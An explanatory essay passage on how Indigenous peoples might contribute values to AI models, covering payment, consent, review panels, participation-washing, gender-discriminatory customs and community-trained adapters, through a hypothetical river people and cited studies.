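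Free access to its models costs the developer little and may be worth a lot to a school or clinic with a good connection, but it is worth much less in villages without reliable internet. Shares in the company would let the people gain from its growth without anyone having to trace a contribution. But the shares could lose value, and they would give the council a financial reason to stay silent about a harmful product.

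### Can a people be paid for its values?

Many people think that some teachings should not have a price. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel argued that buying and selling certain goods changes how people value them. One of his examples is a Swiss village that was a likely site for nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported in 1997 that about half of the residents they surveyed would accept the site, but only about a quarter would when offered yearly compensation. Some residents who had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty seem to have seen the money as a bribe. A council asked to help make AI wiser might react to an offer of payment in the same way.

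Payment doesn't always have this effect. Field trials have found that small rewards usually bring in more blood donors, although blood donation was once the classic example of a gift that money would spoil. Religions have also long distinguished supporting a teacher from selling the teaching. Catholic law lets a priest accept an offering for saying Mass but forbids even the appearance of trade. In Canada, researchers commonly give elders a gift or a fee for their time, and few people think this turns the elders' knowledge into merchandise.

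The worry about corruption applies more to payments that depend on how much a contribution changes the model than to wages and flat fees, which give nobody a reason to change what they teach. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that moralising statements shifted a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes did. Elders paid by influence would therefore have a reason to preach where they would normally tell a story. Contributors could also cheat. In the experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), small changes to the data, some of them imperceptible, raised a contributor's payment to between 185% and 643% of what it should have been.

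Money can also divide a community. The Kani quarrelled over the income from their plant before most of it had arrived. On the river, 60 judges would each receive $400 for comparing chatbot answers, while an elder who spent years learning a story might receive nothing. The councils on either side of the border could dispute the rest. They could avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on shares before they know the amount, as the San and Khoi did for rooibos.

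These are reasons to pay carefully, but they don't justify paying nothing. The judges would be giving 1,200 hours of work to a company that makes $2 billion a year, while the employees who edit the elders' principles are paid. A people may decide that its teachings are beyond price and refuse the money, but a developer that makes that decision for them gets to keep the money.

If the people accept payment, wages could go to the individual judges, and the signing fee could go to a trust run by both councils. An elder who didn't want money for her story could still have the developer pay for her travel to the recording.

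## What say should contributors have over how their values are used?

The river people could receive every payment in the contract and still dislike how the model applies their principles. Suppose the fishing app scolds a child for keeping a trout from a stocked pond. The elders and the child's father would both want this to stop, but the father has never heard of the river people and never agreed to live by their principles.

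A council that controls how a model applies the council's values also has some control over how the model treats everyone who talks to it, whereas a patient who controls the use of her medical scans has little control over what happens to other patients. The council therefore has a strong claim to have its teaching represented correctly, but a weaker claim to decide how the model behaves towards other people.

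Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe the general difficulty in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. If anyone could prove which rules were right, a developer could justify its rules with that proof. But reasonable people disagree about the rules, and even about whether correct ones exist, so supporters of democratic methods want to justify a model's rules by giving a say to everyone the rules affect. The river council can't provide that justification. If the model has 100 million users, the river people make up at most one in 12,500 of them.

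Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for a worldwide vote on a model's values is that it would prevent illegitimate coercion, but this argument works only if those values can coerce the model's users. A father who gets a fishing tip from a model is hardly coerced, since he can open another app, but someone whose benefits office uses only one model has less choice. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards combining expert judgement with public input, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

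### Who should have the last word?

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes collective control of AI from alignment. Control also depends on who takes part and when, which decisions they may influence, and how their input changes the outcome. Contributors could have as little as a right to comment or as much as a model of their own.

One argument for letting contributors advise while the developer decides is that regulators and courts can hold the developer to account for what its model does, but nobody will hold the council to account for bad advice to a stranger. The father can complain to the company or ask his government to regulate it, but he has no vote in the river community. The developer must also reconcile the 12 principles with safety rules, the law and other groups' advice. Vetoes would quickly become unworkable. If 500 communities could each block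 a release, and each independently had a 1% chance of objecting, at least one would object more than 99% of the time.

Someone who did not elect the council did not elect the company either. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, argue that participation exercises run by private bodies cannot substitute for democratic politics. Their argument counts against letting either the company or the council decide matters of serious public concern.

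Others would give contributors authority over what their teaching means. When a case in an American federal court depends on an unclear point of state law, the court can ask the state's highest court what that law means, then decide the rest of the case itself. The council could likewise rule on whether a sentence states its teaching correctly, while the developer decided whether to use it. If the council rejected the wording, the developer would have to rewrite it or leave it out. A stronger version would let the council veto particular uses, so it could allow a school tutor but forbid the fishing app. Without such powers, a people lends its authority to a product it cannot correct. But members argue about what a teaching means, and an official interpretation may favour whoever sits on the council.

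A people could also align its own model without contributing to a common one. The UN Declaration gives Indigenous peoples a right to control their traditional knowledge and imposes no duty to share it. A model that serves everyone will tend to dilute a small people's teaching until nobody objects to it. With its own model, the people could keep the teaching in its own language and change it when the elders changed their minds, and few people would be subject to it without having chosen it. But many members would still use the common model at work or school, and that model would contain no more information about them than before.

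### What a one-line principle leaves out

Anthropologists call an account "thick" if it includes what an act means to the people involved. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example was a wink, which is physically the same as a twitch of the eyelid. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that AI developers rely on thin accounts, inferring people's values from their choices and stated preferences without the context of their lives that explains them.

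New Zealand's Parliament has run into this problem with kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. The Resource Management Act of 1991 first defined it as "the exercise of guardianship", without specifying whose, so anyone could claim to be a guardian. In 1997 Parliament amended the definition to specify guardianship by the Māori of the area, in accordance with their customs. A developer could easily repeat the original mistake with a principle such as "Choose the response that best protects nature for future generations". A model trained on it might tell users to avoid plastic bags, but it would not learn that particular families have duties to a particular harbour, or that a newcomer with a question about the harbour should go to them.

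A similar problem would arise with ubuntu, a southern African idea often put as "a person is a person through other people". In 1995 several judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court drew on ubuntu when the court abolished the death penalty, reasoning that even a murderer keeps his humanity. If a developer reduced ubuntu to "Choose the response that is best for the community", a model could use that rule to defend executions.

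Training adds a further problem because it pushes a model towards whatever scores highest. Schmer-Galunder points out that many values have a right amount. Too much risk-taking, for example, is no longer courage. Timing can matter too, because repaying a gift at once turns it into a purchase. If a scoring model rewarded restraint, the chatbot might start mentioning restraint in every recipe.

Her argument is conceptual, and she tests no models. In Anthropic's experiments, examples with ethical reasoning worked better than examples without it, which suggests that fuller material can preserve more of a value. The river people could supply stories and cases where the rule does not apply. Even so, the part of the teaching about what people owe their ancestors on the river does not apply to a model, which has no ancestors.

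*Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026, *AI and Ethics*) is the best-known recent attempt to bring such concepts into AI, and compares kaitiakitanga with hózhó, a Navajo principle. In an earlier version with the same title, Ray (2024) explained hózhó as harmony, balance and the connection of all things. He recommended compulsory Indigenous representation in AI policymaking, culturally appropriate rules for data, and impact assessments led by communities.

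Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* reports the researchers' caveat that their mechanisms remain theoretical until the communities themselves validate, criticise or refine them. The study is therefore evidence of how two outsiders would apply these concepts, but it does not establish that Māori or Navajo people would accept the result.

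Karaitiana Taiuru, a New Zealand expert on Indigenous data sovereignty, told Mongabay that treating the Māori concept of kaitiakitanga and the Navajo concept of hózhó as comparable is colonial, because it loses the specific content of both. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, said that Navajo people in deserts and in river valleys each have their own local knowledge systems. If so, even a single "Navajo view" would be a summary of different local views.

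The study applies the concepts to developers as well as models, suggesting that Indigenous ecological knowledge could be a basis for asking whether a proposed model is worth the environmental damage. A developer that turned kaitiakitanga into a rule for chatbot answers would leave out this demand on its own conduct. Sapignoli and Hudson, who study Indigenous critiques of science, describe integrating Indigenous knowledge as a process of negotiation and translation that is never neutral. The council therefore has good reason to take part in the translation as well as provide the knowledge.

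### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that developers may use participation to make extraction look fair. They first discuss work that people already do for AI, often unknowingly, such as labelling photographs to prove to a website that they are human. Some people are asked for consent on poor terms.

 Google's contractors, for example, offered members of minority groups small rewards for photographs of their faces and a signature on a form.

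Consultation can also give contributors no real influence. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities require workshops before they approve a building, experts may hold them and ignore what residents want. AI makes this worse because a company consults people in one setting and then sells the product in many others, where their advice may not apply. Birhane and colleagues add a colonial precedent from the 1920s, when Britain ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs, which gave colonial orders an appearance of local participation.

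Other critics object to the questions that developers ask. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that most projects take an AI system's existence for granted and invite people to improve it. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) finds similar assumptions in an OpenAI grant programme for public input, including that the aim is to extract people's values and that people need to reach consensus on them.

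The usual reply is that limited input is better than none. After 1,002 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot, Anthropic used one of their principles in its later models. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, cite this as evidence that the voters had little power. But the principle concerned disability rights, and disabled users are probably better off for it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that such imperfect efforts help organisations learn how to share power. They also warn that a company that commits to a badly run process may have to carry out a bad decision.

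Much depends on whether a little influence leads to more or becomes a substitute for it. The reply is convincing when people who advise a company one year can still bargain, protest or refuse the next. It fails if the company presents their advice as consent or uses it to argue that regulation is unnecessary. Sloane and colleagues would let developers keep consulting people, but want them to ask for consent, pay for the work, design each consultation for its setting, and make long-term commitments where they claim to be pursuing justice. A developer could accept all of this and still keep the final decision, as long as it admitted doing so.

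### A rule that disadvantages women

Suppose one of the 12 principles is that only men may fish the upper pools. A woman in another country asks the model for the best place to fish on her own river. If the model has learned the principle as a rule of conduct, it may direct her to a worse spot.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) that group rights often strengthen the men who control a group. Defenders of self-government reply that outsiders have used women's rights as an excuse to dismantle Indigenous institutions. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged her tribe's membership rule, which admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not those of women who did. The US Supreme Court refused to let her sue the tribe in federal court and left the matter largely to the tribe's own institutions.

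The reasoning in that decision concerns a people governing its own members, so it gives the river council no authority over a woman on another river. The UN Declaration doesn't support such authority either. Under Article 34, Indigenous customs must accord with international human rights standards, and Article 44 guarantees the Declaration's rights equally to men and women.

The developer can still let the model describe the custom accurately to someone who asks about the river people, but it should not train the model to follow the custom when advising others. It also should not soften the principle to "respect traditional fishing roles" and present that as the people's teaching. It can instead decline the principle and tell the council why.

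A company with this power could misuse it by calling any unfamiliar norm harmful. The council should therefore be able to ask which right the norm violates, and whose. The company should answer with a specific harm, such as women receiving worse advice, and not just that some customers may find the norm strange.

A local model doesn't remove the conflict, because half of its users may be women who had little influence over the rule. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that community control could lead to a naive relativism that excuses oppression in the name of culture. In their example, communities license their portrayals to video-game studios, which they suggest may have to moderate the results. Moderation returns some power to the companies, but without it a member would have no protection beyond her own council.

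### Traditions that contradict each other

The river people let the first fish pass. Many peoples of North America's Pacific coast catch the first salmon, share it in a ceremony and return its bones to the water. Both customs honour the fish, but nobody can follow both with the same salmon. A developer that looked for common ground might arrive at "be respectful of salmon", which gives a fisher little help in deciding whether to catch the first one.

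A chatbot can often avoid choosing between the two customs. Peter and Devlin discuss models that present a range of reasonable answers and models that answer from one chosen perspective. A chatbot could describe both customs to someone writing an essay and give the local rule to someone fishing on the river.

An AI system sometimes cannot follow two traditions at once. In some families, relatives hear a grave diagnosis first and decide how to tell the patient, while other traditions hold that the patient must hear it first. A hospital's system should give the patient's own wishes, within the law, more weight than either tradition's contribution to the training data, because the news is about her. The people responsible for the river have a better claim to decide what happens to the first fish.

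### The cost of refusing

A people that refuses to contribute will still appear in the model. According to the United Nations article from September, an AI tool asked for a picture of Indigenous people will probably show feathered headpieces and beadwork. In March, Waatea News (2026) reported Taiuru's concern that systems trained mainly on global data may leave out Indigenous knowledge altogether. If the river council refuses, the model may describe its people using outsiders' accounts, such as a missionary's diary.

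Taiuru concludes that Indigenous people have to take part. "My fear is that if we don't speak out, we will be left behind," he told Mongabay. He also wants peoples to decide which data should never go into AI. Horseherder told Mongabay that she cannot see how knowledge formed over thousands of years could be translated into AI. It might provide information about Indigenous communities, she said, but it would never be an extension of their existence.

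Birhane and colleagues consider collective refusal a form of participation, and cite Te Hiku's decision to keep its recordings from companies. Refusal has the most effect when a developer needs something it cannot copy. Mongabay reports that widespread local protests stopped a data centre Google had proposed in Chile, where communities feared for their water. The river people don't have that leverage over a company that already has the missionary's diary.

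It would be unfair to require a community to contribute before the model describes it accurately. A newspaper that prints a falsehood about a family should correct it whether or not the family gives an interview. In the same way, the developer should let the council report errors without handing over any teachings, and should use the corrections only to fix those errors. It could also train the model to tell users when its sources are old or written by outsiders, and to direct them to what the river people have published themselves. The river people would then lose less by refusing to contribute, though the model would still not have their values.

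### A panel that can reject wording

If the council does contribute, it could appoint a panel to review how the developer uses its principles. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six levels of democratic power over a company's decisions, numbered 0 to 5. Their scheme concerns processes in which participants have a kind of equality, so a council would not automatically qualify, but the levels are still useful for describing a panel's powers.

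| Level | What it would mean for the river people's principles |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer writes the text alone |
| 1 | The panel comments, and the developer does as it likes |
| 2 | The panel's text goes in unless the developer amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | The panel's text is binding within an agreed area, if it is feasible |
| 4 | A binding review starts automatically, for example before each new model |
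| 5 | The people's institutions also decide when and how reviews take place |

A sensible arrangement might give contributors different levels of say over different decisions. The panel's ruling on whether a text states the people's teaching could be binding, with a review before each release. The panel could also propose wording on how the model treats other users. The developer could veto that wording if it would violate someone's rights, but would have to publish its reasons.

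The panel would need to see more than the principles themselves. If the 12 principles lead to 12,000 training texts, nobody on the river will have time to read them all, but a random sample can catch common errors. The chance of finding at least one distorted text is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the share of texts that distort the teaching and n is the number the panel reads. If 5% are distorted, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including one. The panel should also question the finished model, which may behave differently.

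There is little direct evidence about such panels. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate their levels with hypothetical rules on AI persuasion. The nearest working example is probably Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases about posts on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Meta agreed to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts but treats its policy recommendations as advice. A large company can therefore bind itself to outsiders' decisions on narrow questions. But Meta created that board and chose its first leaders, whereas the river people would choose their own panel.

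### Drafting and testing again

A panel that reviews a text once may miss problems that appear only when people use the model. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that citizens and developers repeatedly draft, test and revise a value specification for open national models, using Denmark as their example.

Anyone taking part could propose a provision or challenge an existing one, and a joint committee of developers and citizens would decide. The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). To count as contested, a disagreement would have to persist after informed discussion, be shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concern values rather than facts. The document would then show the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing and a note of who proposed it. The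 same committee would draft both so that the minority's text isn't worse written.

This scheme would suit the two salmon customs well, because the document could record both, name the peoples who hold each, and leave each local service to apply the right one. Readers could also see from the record if the same people kept ending up in the minority.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed as long as saboteurs, citizens who tried to insert harmful provisions, made up no more than 55% of the population. The limit was 80% when saboteurs only flooded the committee with false disagreements. Even with no saboteurs, only 77% of the harmless proposals were adopted, because the committee could handle just 20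 items a round.

The simulation assumed that every developer was honest, which critics of participation-washing doubt. This assumption also explains why, when at least three-quarters of citizens had bad intentions, a committee with no developers typically produced an almost entirely harmful document, while a committee with three-quarters developers kept it almost free of harm. The researchers acknowledge that the safest committee in the model is therefore the one that gives citizens the least power.

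The simulation also had no separate communities, so it cannot show whether the procedure protects a small people. If a lottery filled the citizens' seats, a people making up one in 1,000 of the population would get one of the 25 in only about one draw in 40, so the river people would need a reserved seat. Beltoft and colleagues have not yet tested the process with real citizens and repeated training runs, and they concede that its design can hardly prevent participation-washing.

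### Models that communities align themselves

Peter and Devlin would move some decisions out of the common model. In one of their two invented cases, a video game includes characters from real communities. Each community trains a removable adapter that governs how its characters speak. The community licenses the adapter to game studios and can revoke the licence if it dislikes a storyline. Members who disagree with the portrayal can form a subgroup and train their own adapter.

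Their other case is a chatbot that informs voters before an election. They reject full community control here because a separate chatbot for each political party could trap voters in echo chambers. They prefer central oversight with input from parties, citizens and independent monitors. A people has a strong claim to decide how a game portrays it, but no party should decide what a chatbot tells every voter, because that would affect many more people outside the group in control.

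Both cases are fictional. Peter and Devlin call for tests of whether communities would find the portrayals acceptable and whether an adapter can overcome the original model's biases. Many communities also lack the money and expertise to train an adapter. A studio could offer to train one for them, but then the studio would make many of the choices.

Community-run projects offer firmer evidence, though about simpler tools. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who worked on machine translation for African languages. Participants chose their own roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced tests for translation from English into 39 languages. Because they shared their results openly, companies could use them without supporting the network. Te Hiku Media kept more control by withholding its data. Translation and speech recognition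 are easier to check than moral advice, so neither project shows that a community could align a general chatbot to its own satisfaction.

Some Indigenous researchers want to ask first what counts as intelligence. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2025) presents a research programme that places AI within Indigenous knowledge frameworks, whereas most projects try to fit Indigenous knowledge into existing AI. A people that took this approach might decide not to build a chatbot.

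The councils on the river could begin with an adapter for a local fishing service. They would decide what it advises about the salmon run, and national law would still protect the women who use it. The opening screen could show whose teaching the service follows, so a visitor who disliked the advice could use another service. The father has less choice if the same principles are hidden inside a model that he uses for everything.
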